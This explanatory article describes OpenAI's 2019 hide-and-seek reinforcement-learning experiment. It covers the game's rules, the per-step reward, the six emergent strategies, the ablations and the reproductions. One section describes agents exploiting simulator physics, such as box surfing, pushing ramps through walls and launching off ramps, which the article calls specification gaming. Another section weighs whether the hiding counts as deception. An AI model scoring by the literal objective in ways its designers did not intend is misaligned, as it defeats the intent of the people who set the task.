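# Hiding Strategies in OpenAI's Hide-and-Seek Experiment, and Whether They Count as Deception

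## The rules of the game and how it is scored

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, simulated agents played a team game of hide-and-seek hundreds of millions of times and improved by trial and error. Bowen Baker, Ingmar Kanitscheider, Todor Markov and four colleagues at OpenAI published the research in September 2019 as *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. The hiders scored by staying out of sight, and the seekers scored by keeping at least one hider in view. Agents got no credit for touching a box or a ramp, but during training the hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to get over the walls, and the hiders learned to counter that. OpenAI admitted that it had not known its simulated world allowed some of these strategies. Whether any of this hiding counts as deception depends on what a seeker can perceive and exactly what the score measures.

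### The arena, the objects and the three actions

The game runs in a physics simulator, a program that computes how solid bodies move, slide and collide. The play area is a square with 18-metre sides. For each episode, or complete game, the program generates a new layout with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can move the boxes and ramps but not the walls. *SRL* (2023), a paper on software for very large training runs, uses the game as a test case with the same numbers of agents and objects.

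Researchers train agents on many random layouts in the hope that a small fraction of the layouts will bring out a new skill, according to *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), a later OpenAI paper on choosing training layouts automatically. Without this variety, an agent could also memorize a single room.

An episode lasts 240 time steps. The first 40 per cent of it, 96 steps, is the preparation phase: seekers cannot move, nobody scores, and hiders may run away or rearrange the furniture. After that the seekers are free. At every step an agent has three kinds of action open to it, and it can combine them:

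- It can move, by pushing itself along the floor and by turning.
- It can grab the nearest box or ramp within reach in front of it, and drag the object for as long as it holds on.
- It can lock a box or ramp, which fixes the object to the spot.

Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A hider can release a box that a fellow hider has locked, but a seeker cannot. Seekers can lock objects too, and hiders cannot unlock those. A locked box makes a good wall because the other team cannot move it, while the team inside can still unlock it.

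Some later papers use a smaller "quadrant" version of the game, which Baker and colleagues describe in an appendix. Its numbers should not be mixed with those above. The arena has a single room in one corner, with one or two doors. Kanitscheider and Edwards ran it with two hiders, two seekers, two boxes and one ramp. They also enlarged the arena from 6 to 9 metres, which makes skills harder to find because agents discover how to use objects by chance, and this happens less often in a larger space. They lengthened the episode from 80 to 160 steps to give agents more time to cross the arena.

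### What an agent observes

At each step, the simulator gives every agent a list of numbers rather than a camera image. The list contains the agent's own position, orientation and velocity, and the same kind of data for the other agents and objects that the agent can currently perceive.

An agent can perceive other agents and objects only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks its line of sight to them. The simulator masks any that don't meet both conditions, so the agent, in OpenAI's words, "has no information of them". A seeker therefore can't see a hider crouching behind a box or wall, even directly ahead. It also can't see a hider standing in the open behind its back, because the cone leaves 225 degrees of the circle uncovered.

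Each agent also has 30 range sensors spread all the way around its body, about one for every 12 degrees. They resemble lidar, the laser ranging that some self-driving cars use. Each sensor returns only the distance to the nearest object in its direction. From these readings, a seeker outside a shelter can tell that there is a surface two metres away, but not what is behind it.

The agents' network also has a memory component, an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns in training what to keep and what to drop. When a hider moves behind a wall, its entry disappears from the seeker's observations, and only the LSTM could then retain any information about its last position. Tests are needed to show whether agents use it this way. Each agent has its own memory and acts on its own observations. None of the three actions sends a message,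 so teammates can coordinate only by observing one another and the objects they move.

### How the agents learn

The agents learn through reinforcement learning. A program tries actions without being shown the right ones, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to more reward more likely. A neural network called the policy turns an agent's observations into actions, and training makes many small changes to the numbers inside that network.

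The policy does not chase the reward of the present moment. Training pushes it towards a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for a little less:

return at step t = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at a step and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. The formula explains how agents can learn from a phase in which nobody scores. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), which uses the quadrant game, sets γ to 0.998. At that value, a reward 96 steps away, the full length of the preparation phase in the main game, keeps about 83 per cent of its value. Dragging a box at the very start earns no immediate reward, but if the box later keeps a hider out of sight, most of the reward for staying hidden is credited to that early move.

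Assigning that credit is easier with a second network, the critic, which predicts the return that an agent can expect from a given situation. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than the critic predicted, and less likely when they lead to worse ones. The critic receives the positions of everything in the arena, including those masked from the players. It is used only in training, so it does not reveal hidden positions to the seekers during a game. The policy that plays relies on the vision cone, the range sensors and its memory.

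The agents train by self-play, learning by playing against copies of themselves. Baker and colleagues used one shared policy for all agents, and each agent runs it on its own observations and with its own memory. An agent's opponents are therefore never much better or worse than it is, and they improve as it does.

Self-play produces what the paper's title calls an autocurriculum, a sequence of changing tasks that competing learners create for each other, rather than lessons a teacher arranges from easy to hard. The rules of hide-and-seek stay the same, but once the hiders learn to block a doorway, a seeker that only knows how to chase faces a new problem. When the seeker solves it, the hiders face a new problem too.

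The score is a poor measure of skill. Kanitscheider and Edwards point out that a team can earn a high reward because it plays well or because its opponents play badly. Hider reward also rises and falls as each side learns to counter the other. To tell whether agents had learned something new, the researchers measured how far the ramps moved during preparation and over the whole episode.

### The reward

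The score belongs to the team. At each step after the preparation phase, every hider and every seeker receives one of two amounts:

| Situation at that step | Each hider | Each seeker |
|---|---|---|
| No seeker sees any hider | +1 | −1 |
| At least one seeker sees at least one hider | −1 | +1 |

During preparation, everyone receives 0. Baker and colleagues give these amounts without stressing that they apply at every time step, but Kanitscheider and Edwards explicitly call the reward per-time-step, and *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* uses the same rule.

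The arithmetic for a whole episode (leaving the discount aside) is short. Of the 240 steps, 96 go to preparation, and 144 remain. If k is the number of those steps at which some seeker sees some hider, then

total for each hider = (144 − k) − k = 144 − 2k

and each seeker gets the same number with the opposite sign. Suppose that one hider is careless and a seeker has it in view for 30 steps. The hiders collect +1 for 114 steps and −1 for 30, so every hider ends on +84, including the two that nobody ever saw, and every seeker ends on −84. The best possible result for the hiders is +144, the worst is −144, and the teams break even if some hider is in view for exactly half of the scored time.

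k is the number of steps in which seekers see at least one hider. If they see three hiders one after another, for ten steps each, k is 30 and the hiders again finish on +84. If they see all three during the same ten steps, k is 10 and the hiders finish on +124, although each hider is in view for just as long. One visible hider is therefore enough to lose the step for the whole team, and a second in the same step doesn't lower the score further. This gives hiders a reason to protect each other and to bring everybody into the shelter before closing it.

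Hiders are scored at every step, so a hider that gets out of view one step sooner improves the total by two points. This lets the agents learn from small improvements long before any of them can build a wall. If hiders scored only by finishing a whole game unseen, the episode with 30 exposed steps would be a failure, no better than one in which the seekers saw a hider from start to finish.

An agent that strays too far outside the play area also receives a penalty of −10. OpenAI says it wanted to confine behaviour to a reasonable space, since hiders could otherwise avoid being seen by running off across an open plain. A team earns ten points in ten good steps, so even a short excursion is not worthwhile. The penalty is the only part of the score where one team's loss is not the other's gain, because no hider gains points when a seeker strays. In Kanitscheider and Edwards's quadrant version,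 it also applies to an agent that carries an object out of bounds.

The reward depends on whether a seeker sees a hider, and on nothing else about the seeker's state. If a seeker watches a hider enter a closed shelter and then circles the walls, the hiders still earn +1 at every step, even if the seeker remembers the hider's exact position. If a seeker heads for the wrong end of the arena because its memory is wrong, but happens to turn and catch a hider in its vision cone on the way, the seekers earn +1. Misleading a seeker therefore earns the hiders nothing by itself. A false expectation can help them only indirectly, by sending the seeker somewhere with no view of them.

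### Three points that the paper leaves open

Baker and colleagues do not specify how the program decides that a seeker "sees" a hider when it calculates the reward. The obvious reading is that it applies the same two tests as for a seeker's observations, an unobstructed line and the 135-degree cone. But they also describe the hiders' task as avoiding the seekers' line of sight, which could mean any unobstructed line, whichever way the seeker is facing. On that reading, a hider in the open behind a seeker's back would count as seen despite being outside the cone. It is also unclear which point on a hider's body the line has to reach, which matters when the edge of a box hides part of the hider. These questions matter little for the shelters, because a closed wall blocks the view of a seeker on the floor outside on either reading.

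The paper also does not specify whether the line of sight is three-dimensional or drawn on a flat floor plan. This would matter once seekers leave the floor. The shelters have walls but no roof, and a seeker can use a ramp to get on top of them. If the line is three-dimensional, the seeker could then look down at the hiders. On a floor plan, the wall would block its view until it crossed to the inner side, which the ramp also lets it do.

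Baker and colleagues do not say whether the seekers can watch the hiders build while they are frozen, and this is the remaining gap that bears most directly on concealment. OpenAI describes the seekers as "immobilized" and *SRL* describes them as unable to move, but neither description mentions a limit on what they can see. The paper's rules for observation make no exception for the preparation phase, so a frozen seeker probably still observes whatever passes through its vision cone. The seekers are physically present during preparation, since the paper describes a variant of the game with food in which they can be pushed around during that phase.

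*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) describes an independent rebuild of the game in which seekers observe the hiders' positions during preparation if a hider enters their field of view. The rebuild differs from OpenAI's game in other ways (an episode has 3,072 steps, and agents decide only at every third one), so it doesn't establish what OpenAI's seekers observed, only that this arrangement is workable. If OpenAI's game had the same arrangement, a shelter built in front of a frozen seeker blocked its view of the hiders but did not keep their location secret.

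## The six strategies in the order training produced them

Over nearly 500 million episodes, the agents' play went through six phases. Each new phase began when one team found a way to beat the other team's current strategy. Benson reported in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that the games took five days, with around 4,000 running in parallel.

| Phase | Team that changed its play | Episodes played by then | Episodes since the previous phase |
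|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | early in training | – |
| Shelters | hiders | 25 million | – |
| Ramp use | seekers | 100 million | 75 million |
| Ramp defence | hiders | 110 million | 10 million |
| Box surfing | seekers | 380 million | 270 million |
| Surf defence | hiders | about 458 million | about 78 million |

The figure for surf defence comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. All are approximate. Baker and colleagues plotted the average of three separate training runs, and press accounts give the same order but different figures. Quanta Magazine puts box surfing at almost 390 million games, while *Ready or Not*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, puts it at around 450 million and the first shelters at 22 million.

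Later strategies built on earlier ones. By the end of training, the hiders still built shelters and locked ramps, and had also learned to lock spare boxes.

### Running and chasing

An untrained policy picks its actions more or less at random, but some of those actions happen to score points. If a hider moves behind a wall while its teammates are also out of view, the team earns +1 for every step they all stay hidden. If a seeker turns the same way as a passing hider, it keeps the hider in its vision cone for a few steps longer. Training makes both moves more common. Hiders learn to get away from seekers and seekers learn to follow them, which Baker and colleagues describe as crude running and chasing.

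In an episode of this kind, the hiders spend the preparation phase moving away from the seekers, perhaps putting a wall or two between them. Neither team makes much use of the boxes and ramps yet. Once the seekers can move, they wander until one of them sees a hider and chases it. The hider can break the line of sight by going round a corner, but the seeker soon follows.

Running away becomes less effective as the seekers get better at chasing. Both teams have the same kind of body and the same actions, so a hider can't count on outrunning a seeker, and the whole team loses the step if one hider falls behind and is seen. Hiders need something that stays between them and the seekers wherever the seekers go, and the random layouts don't always provide it.

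### Shelters

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build their own cover by moving boxes together or against existing walls and locking them in place. At least three boxes in every layout are elongated, which makes them useful as walls. The hiders can also time the work, because every agent observes how much of the preparation phase is left.

Baker and colleagues plot the agents' paths through one sample episode of each strategy. In an episode with a shelter, each hider grips a box while the seekers are frozen and drags it to the building site, often a corner or a stretch of wall that can form part of the shelter. The hiders lock each box as it reaches its place, get inside, and close the last gap. When the seekers are released, they can roam the whole arena but see only boxes and walls. If the shelter holds, the hiders collect the full +144.

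Training could have reached this point in small stages, although Baker and colleagues don't reconstruct them. A box that a hider happens to bump into the right place blocks the view for a few timesteps, a box in a doorway blocks it for longer, and a locked box keeps blocking it, so each accident earns a little more reward than the one before.

A closed shelter both hides the hiders and keeps the seekers out. The reward depends only on sight, but a single box blocks a seeker's view only until the seeker walks around it. Because seekers can go anywhere on the floor, the hiders need cover on every side. When that cover is made of solid boxes that the seekers can't move, it also stops them from walking in. This matters as much as the cover, since a seeker that got inside would see the hiders immediately.

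Hiders in a closed shelter are safe because a seeker can't get in or see inside, whatever it knows, whereas hiding in a cupboard works only if the other player doesn't think of the cupboard.

The hiders also built as a team. Baker and colleagues observed that each hider often brought its own box to the site, which saves time in a phase of only 96 steps. The hiders cannot send messages, so they must coordinate by watching one another or through habits that training has built into their shared policy.

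### Ramp use

The seekers found no way into the shelters for another 75 million episodes. At about 100 million episodes, they learned to bring a ramp to the shelter and use it to get over the wall.

An episode of ramp use starts like the previous kind, with the hiders shut in and the seekers outside. A seeker then drags one of the two ramps to a wall of the shelter, runs up it and drops inside. It can now see the hiders, so the seekers score on every step. The walls now put the hiders at a disadvantage, because they are in a small space with a seeker and have to unlock and move a box to get out.

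The long wait is understandable because a seeker facing a good shelter gets −1 at every step whatever it does, so few actions look better than others. Dragging a ramp helps only if the ramp ends up close to the wall, facing the right way, and the seeker then climbs it. The seekers probably needed some luck with the layouts, such as an episode where a ramp already stood next to the shelter and a seeker only had to run up it.

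Ramp use also shows that the shelter did not work by keeping the seekers from knowing where to go. A seeker that drags a ramp to the shelter wall has gone to the right place before it can see any hiders there. It may have watched the hiders go in, or training may have taught it to climb into closed rings of boxes. The shelter stopped working once the seekers had a way over the wall.

### Two answers to the ramp

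The hiders developed a counter after only 10 million more episodes, by far the shortest gap in the sequence. They could already drag and lock objects, and only had to do the same to the ramps. During the preparation phase, they moved the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they would build, and locked them there.

The hiders had to both drag the ramp to the edge and lock it there. If they locked it next to the shelter, a seeker could still run up it and get over the wall. The seekers could drag an unlocked ramp back from the edge, but they couldn't unlock one that the hiders had locked.

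This defence takes time, though, because the hiders now have to deal with two ramps and build a shelter in the same 96 steps. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019) reports that a pair of hiders often didn't have time to both go after ramps, so one prepared the shelter while the other dealt with the ramps. This goes further than each hider fetching its own box, because the two are now doing different jobs.

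The simpler quadrant arena has a corner room with fixed walls, so the hiders don't have to build an enclosure and only need to block the doors with boxes. Baker and colleagues saw one hider pass a box to its teammate to do this. The seekers then learned to put the ramp against the outside of the room and climb in, as in the main arena. Agents in the quadrant arena can't lock ramps, so the hiders learned to drag the ramp into the room before blocking the doors.

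The hiders' way of dealing with ramps suits each arena. A hider that can't lock a ramp has to put it somewhere the seekers can't reach, and the only such place is behind the barrier. This is practical in the arena with one ramp and a ready-made room. The main arena has two ramps, and a shelter made of boxes would have to be big enough to hold both ramps and up to three hiders. Locking the ramps elsewhere avoids the need for such a large shelter.

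The seekers are left with no ramp at all in the quadrant arena. In the main arena, they can't move the ramps but can still climb them. Being able to climb them made no difference for the next 270 million episodes, because a ramp at the edge of the play area led nowhere.

OpenAI reports that ramp defence was the last phase in the quadrant arena, while the main arena produced two more. It doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that the seekers' last invention, described in the next phase, needs a ramp to climb and a loose box to stand on. Once the quadrant hiders have shut themselves in, the ramp is inside with them and the boxes are in the doorways.

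Popular accounts sometimes confuse the two arenas. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* reports that the hiders learned to take the ramp inside after around 85 million games. That figure seems to be the sum of the main arena's 75 million and 10 million, without the first 25 million, applied to behavior from the quadrant arena. TechTalks' *What happens when AI plays hide-and-seek 500 million times* (2019) separates the arenas and gives 50 million episodes for the whole progression in the simple quadrant arena.

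### Box surfing

Baker's team thought ramp defence would be the last strategy, because the hiders had apparently taken away the only tool that could get a seeker over a wall. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four phases had surprised the researchers, who had expected the agents to chase, hide and build forts. Training then ran for more than twice as many episodes as it already had before the seekers began to ride on boxes, at about 380 million episodes. "We were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge," Baker told Benson.

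The boxes are too high to climb from the floor, so a seeker needs several steps to get onto one:

1. It finds a box that the hiders have left unlocked and drags it to the edge of the play area, next to a locked ramp.
2. It runs up the ramp and moves across onto the top of the box.
3. It grips the box underneath it and pushes itself towards the shelter, and the box slides along with it.
4. At the shelter wall it is already high enough to go over, and it drops in among the hiders.

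The third step would fail in the real world. A person standing on a crate can't move it across a room by pushing on it, because every forward push on the crate comes with an equal backward push on the person. They would have to push against something else, such as the floor or a wall.

The simulated agents don't have to push against anything. Their movement action applies a force directly to their own bodies, as if an invisible hand were shoving them, and it works whether or not they are touching the ground. The grab action then binds the agent to the box, so the same force has to move both of them:

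acceleration = (F − friction) ÷ (mass of agent + mass of box)

F is the force from the movement action, and friction is the drag of the floor on the box. For the person on the crate, F is zero because the forces between person and crate cancel out. For the agent, F comes from outside the agent and the box, so the box moves if F is larger than the friction.

The designers wanted agents to move around and drag boxes, and box surfing happens when an agent does both while standing on the box. Quanta Magazine points out that the rules didn't forbid climbing on boxes. The researchers hadn't considered what the movement force would do when an agent was standing on one.

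The seekers may have taken so long to find this strategy because it requires a long chain of actions. Dragging a box away from the shelter to a ramp at the edge of the arena gains a seeker nothing unless it also climbs up, gets onto the box, grips it and steers it the right way. Even ramp use, which had fewer steps, took 75 million episodes to learn. The hiders had also helped by locking the ramps, which kept them still while a seeker lined up a box.

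According to Quanta Magazine, a seeker riding on top of a box can also see over walls. If that is true, the reward must use a three-dimensional line of sight, which the paper doesn't specify, and a surfing seeker could start scoring before it enters the shelter. The strategy works without this advantage, since the seeker ends up inside the shelter.

A complete shelter and two locked ramps no longer protected the hiders, because a seeker could use any loose box in the arena to get over the wall.

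### Surf defence

By about 458 million episodes, the hiders had learned to lock the boxes too. During the preparation phase, they locked the boxes they weren't going to use, then built their shelter from the rest. A seeker could still climb the locked ramp, but it had no box to bring alongside because the locked boxes couldn't be moved.

Baker and colleagues found that hider reward kept falling even after the hiders had discovered surf defence. *Ready or Not* calls the strategy unbeatable, and TechTalks writes that it leaves the seekers no way to discover the hiders. Those descriptions may hold for an episode in which the hiders manage to lock everything, but they don't fit the average episode.

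They think the likely reason is time, because teams of one or two hiders often can't lock all the boxes before the seekers are free to move. The step counts make this plausible. In the hardest layout, a lone hider has 96 steps to handle nine boxes and two ramps, or fewer than nine steps per object. In that time it has to reach each object, drag the ones that need moving, and finish a shelter. In the easiest layout, three hiders have 288 steps between them to handle three boxes and two ramps, or more than 57 per object.

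Locking most of the boxes doesn't help the hiders much either, because if they lock eight of nine, the seekers can use the ninth to surf. As the seekers get better at surfing, they gain in every episode where a box is still loose, while the hiders gain only when they have locked enough boxes to stop them. The hiders' average reward can therefore fall even when they have the right strategy.

Baker and colleagues also found that, compared with a single hider, two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes and three locked 36 per cent more. They take this as a sign that larger teams divide the labour and achieve what a smaller team could not.

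The figures support the second half of that claim better than the first. Two hiders who ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. Observers saw hiders do things such as fetch separate boxes, pass a box across, or leave the ramps to one team member, which is better evidence of a real division of labour. A second hider adds only a quarter, which is unsurprising because some layouts have just three boxes and a lone hider may already lock them all.

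### Other exploits of the simulated world

Box surfing was the exploit that changed the course of the main experiment, but agents also found others. OpenAI notes that agents often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine, and Packt Hub reproduces OpenAI's list of examples.

When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly. The box would have given them cover.

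Hiders also found a third way to deal with ramps, which was to get rid of them. They exploited the contact physics, the part of the simulator that calculates what happens when solid bodies touch. If they pushed a ramp against the outer wall at certain angles, it went through, as Benson describes, and the seekers never got it back. This is better for the hiders than locking a ramp, because no ramp is left at the edge for a seeker to climb.

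Seekers learned that they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI announced this in a message on the day it published the research, and said in another that the agents had ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics". The Sociable reprints both messages.

In the variant with food, hiders can push the frozen seekers around, and Baker and colleagues describe seekers ending up trapped in a corner. A trapped seeker can't catch anyone, however much it knows, so the hiders got just as good a reward by shutting in the seekers as by shutting in themselves.

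These exploits differ in how far they depart from what the designers intended. Pushing a ramp through a solid wall relies on an error in the simulation. Running off with a box was possible without any error, because no rule yet prohibited it. Box surfing falls in between, because the simulator worked as programmed but its programmers hadn't foreseen the result. OpenAI lists box surfing both as an exploit and as one of the six strategies. Later writers have used it as an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well by the literal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

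### What the counts of moved and locked objects show

The division into six phases is partly a matter of judgement, because someone has to decide when the agents' play has changed in kind. The score does not help identify these changes, so Baker and colleagues kept statistics on the objects. For each episode, they recorded the greatest distance that any box and any ramp moved, and how many boxes and ramps were locked at the end. They took the same measurements at the end of the preparation phase, which helps separate what the hiders did from what the seekers did.

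Most of the phases show up in these numbers:

- When shelters appear, the hiders move and lock boxes much more during preparation.
- When the seekers learn to use ramps, ramp movement after preparation increases.
- When box surfing appears, box movement after preparation increases slightly.
- When surf defence appears, the number of boxes locked during preparation goes up.

The evidence is good for the shelters and for surf defence, where the hiders' new behaviour consists of moving and locking things, but weaker for box surfing. A slight rise in box movement could just as well come from seekers dragging boxes along the floor. The measurement doesn't record whether anybody was standing on the box, so the researchers had to watch the seekers to know they were surfing. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit, that an object's total movement doesn't show which direction the agents moved it.

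### No decoys, feints or secret building

Human hiders could build a second, empty shelter to draw the seekers away, set off in one direction while a seeker is watching and double back once it stops watching, or wait to build until they were out of the frozen seekers' view. Baker and colleagues report nothing like this in any of the six phases, in the quadrant arena or in the other variants of the game.

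Something like this may have happened without anyone noticing. The statistics on moved and locked objects count a box in a decoy the same as a box in a real shelter. A hider that builds behind a wall might be avoiding the seekers' view or just using the wall. But the researchers did watch the agents play, and they were interested enough in odd behaviour to publish a list of it, so they would probably have noticed if hiders regularly built decoys.

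Hiders also have little reason to build a decoy, since it could help only when the seekers have a way into the real shelter. Suppose an empty shelter delayed a surfing seeker by 20 steps. Each hider would get +1 instead of −1 for each of those steps, a gain of 40 points. But the decoy would take boxes and preparation time, which are both scarce. If the hiders used that time to lock the last loose box instead, the seeker couldn't surf at all, and the hiders would keep getting +1 per step for the rest of the episode.

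The seekers' two later strategies support the same conclusion. Ramp use and box surfing are both ways of getting over a wall, not ways of searching. If the hiders' main advantage had been that the seekers didn't know where they were, one would expect the seekers to have learned to search better, for instance by sweeping the arena in a pattern or splitting up to cover more ground.

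## What the strategies depended on, and who has reproduced them

Baker and colleagues tested what the six phases depended on by retraining the agents with parts of the set-up changed, a method called ablation. They found that competition alone did not guarantee the later phases.

### Batch size and computing time

The program collects a batch of recent play before each small adjustment to the policy. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* measures batch size in chunks of ten consecutive time steps, so the default batch of 64,000 chunks contains 640,000 steps.

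With the default batch of 64,000 chunks, the agents took 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion frames) and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. With larger batches, they reached it sooner because they needed fewer updates. Halving the batch to 32,000 chunks made little difference to the number of episodes needed, but agents trained with 16,000 or 8,000 chunks never reached ramp defence.

Baker and colleagues don't explain why the small batches failed. They probably failed because useful accidents are too rare. The default batch holds at most the equivalent of 2,700 complete games, and a batch of 8,000 chunks at most 330. If a seeker climbs into a shelter by chance in one game out of a thousand, the default batch contains two or three examples, while most small batches contain none.

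The figure of 132.3 million doesn't match the paper's account of the phases, where ramp defence appears at about 110 million episodes. Baker and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower figure may mark when the behaviour first shows up in the averaged curves, and the higher one when a run passed some stricter test, but they don't describe such a test.

At 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours, nearly 500 million episodes would take a little over five days, which fits the five days Benson reported.

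All six phases still appeared when each agent had its own policy instead of sharing one, but the agents needed more episodes to get through them.

### Varied layouts and moving shields

Variety in the layouts makes the game harder to master, because agents have to cope with more situations. Baker and colleagues nevertheless found that it helped the strategies to appear. They removed the variety piece by piece and kept the batch size constant:

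| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2, with moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2, with moving shields |
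| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

The walls made the biggest difference. With random walls, all six phases appeared even when one hider played one seeker, so the strategies don't depend on teamwork. Without walls, teams of one to three got no further than ramp defence, and single hiders no further than the second phase.

The paper doesn't explain why walls matter so much, but its sample episodes suggest one reason. Hiders in the open build a shelter from three boxes, while hiders next to a wall need only two. A lone hider has 96 steps to build the shelter and may not have time to place a third box.

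In two of the settings without walls, lone hiders instead ran away and used a box as a movable shield. A box moves with the agent that grips it, so a hider can keep one between itself and the seeker.

Baker and colleagues list using a box as a movable shield among the less sophisticated strategies, but it comes closer to pure concealment than a shelter does, because it blocks the seeker's view without stopping the seeker from walking up to the hider. The shield helps only while it stands between the two agents, so the hider has to keep adjusting it as the seeker moves. This is difficult because the box also blocks the hider's view, leaving it to rely on what it last saw or on glimpses past the edge of the box. A second seeker coming from another side would see the hider at once, which may be why the paper reports shields only for one-on-one games.

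The minimum number of elongated boxes affected how much practice the agents needed, as did whether a lock belonged to the whole team or to a single agent. Baker and colleagues report that such design choices could drastically increase the amount of play required, but they give no figures.

The trained agents could handle somewhat larger games than those they had practised on. Baker and colleagues tested them without further training in games with four to six hiders instead of at most three, three or four ramps instead of two, or additional boxes. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, which suggests that they had not simply memorized a routine for a fixed number of objects. Some decline was to be expected, since every extra hider has to stay out of sight and every extra ramp takes time to secure.

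### What the critic has to know

Baker and colleagues also replaced the usual critic, which has full information about the arena, with a masked critic, which receives only what the agent can observe. With the same amount of computing, agents trained this way learned ramp use but not ramp defence.

The way training assigns credit helps explain this. At each step, the program calculates a surprise, which is the reward received plus the critic's new prediction, minus its old one:

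δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V(t+1) − V(t)

Here r is the reward, V is the critic's prediction and γ is the discount factor, 0.998. The credit for an action is the surprise at that step plus all later surprises, with each counting for less than the one before:

credit(t) = δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

Baker and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so each surprise counts for about 94.8 per cent as much as the previous one. After 96 steps, the length of the preparation phase, the weight falls to about 0.6 per cent. A hider that locks a ramp at the start therefore gets almost no direct credit from the points it scores once the seekers are free. Most of the credit has to come from a rise in the critic's prediction when the hider locks the ramp.

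A critic with full information can learn that locked ramps far from a closed shelter lead to a good score. A masked critic stops receiving a ramp's position once the hider turns away from it, so it can't detect a seeker dragging that ramp towards the shelter. Its predictions are then too vague for the hider to be rewarded for locking ramps in advance. This explanation is an inference from the formula. Baker and colleagues conclude only that full information was critical at the scale of their training, and a masked critic might succeed with more computation.

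Hiders may not need to predict what seekers will do to defend against ramps, even though locking the ramps in advance looks like foresight. Training with a well-informed critic can make locking ramps a habit that works whether or not the hider represents the seeker's plans.

Baker and colleagues also compared two versions of the part of the network that combines information about different objects. The standard version uses attention, which learns which objects matter to each other. A simpler version that pools the information needed more episodes but slightly less time, because each calculation took less compute.

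### Curiosity instead of opponents

Baker and colleagues compared competition with another source of motivation by training agents without hide-and-seek and rewarding them for novelty. In the simplest method, the program counts the number of times a state has occurred, N, and gives a reward of 0.1/√N. The reward is 0.1 the first time a state occurs and 0.01 the hundredth time.

The result depended on what counted as a state. When the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent moved around a lot and shifted the boxes often. The boxes moved much less when the state also included their rotation and velocity, or everything a group of agents could observe. These details can combine in so many ways that an agent can find new combinations without doing anything useful with a box.

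A second method rewards the agent when one network fails to predict the output of another, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. It did slightly better than counting when the agents had full observations. Baker and colleagues conclude that counting works in a complex world only if a person first picks out the interesting details, whereas opponents give hiders a reason to move boxes without that help. They measured how far agents and boxes moved, which doesn't establish that rewarding novelty could never lead to building.

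### Games with food

Baker and colleagues also changed what earned the agents points. In the first of these games, they put five food pellets in a small central area to see whether hiders would build their shelters somewhere else. After the preparation phase, each pellet could earn the hiders one point per time step if every hider was out of sight and the food was close and visible to them.

The hiders adapted by locking the ramps at the boundary and building a shelter around the food, so they could eat it unseen. The game went through the first four phases. The amount of food the hiders ate fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders learned to build, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to lock the ramps.

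The second game had a single pellet that disappeared when a hider came close and reappeared elsewhere in a central square. A small shelter was no longer enough, because the next pellet might appear outside it. What the hiders built depended on the size of the square compared with the play area:

- With sides one sixth as long, they learned to enclose the whole square after about 15 billion samples of play.
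- With sides one fifth as long, they learned the same thing after about 45 billion samples.
- With sides one quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

The hiders built shelters to secure food only when the enclosure was small enough to manage. In the largest version, a bigger shelter could still have earned more reward, but the hiders learned to build a safer, simpler one.

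The third game dropped the reward for hiding. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets over a large central area, and for each one the seekers collected, they gained three points and the hiders lost three. An episode lasted 200 steps. Only the hiders could move during the first 100, and they had to stand still during the last 60 while the seekers collected pellets.

After about 70 billion samples, the three hiders learned to push the two frozen seekers into a corner and wall them in with elongated boxes. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance. When they had finished, the third quickly fetched a box and closed the trap, leaving the other two hiders a way out. The hiders used two boxes to make the trap more secure.

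The hiders learned the trap with or without a penalty for coming too close to the outer wall. The standard version of this game applied the penalty only after preparation. Without the penalty, the hiders learned the trap in half the time, and one hider stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers into the corner with a long box, but they took twice as long to learn this.

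These games suggest that the hiders learned to control where others could go, and that the reward determined how they used this skill. They walled themselves in when they scored for staying unseen, enclosed the food when they could also score by eating it, and walled in the seekers when they scored only by eating and concealment had no value.

Trapping the seekers could also work in the standard game, because solid boxes around a seeker would block its view. Baker and colleagues don't report hiders doing this in that game. The hiders may have had little reason to look for it once their own shelter earned them nearly the maximum score.

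### Reproductions up to ramp defence

OpenAI published code for the game as *multi-agent-emergence-environments*, but *SRL* points out that the company did not release Rapid, the system that ran the training, or disclose how much computing power it had used. *SRL* reported reproducing the first four phases in 2023. In May 2024, a user asked on the code's issue page whether anyone could reproduce the training, but the question isn't evidence that nobody could.

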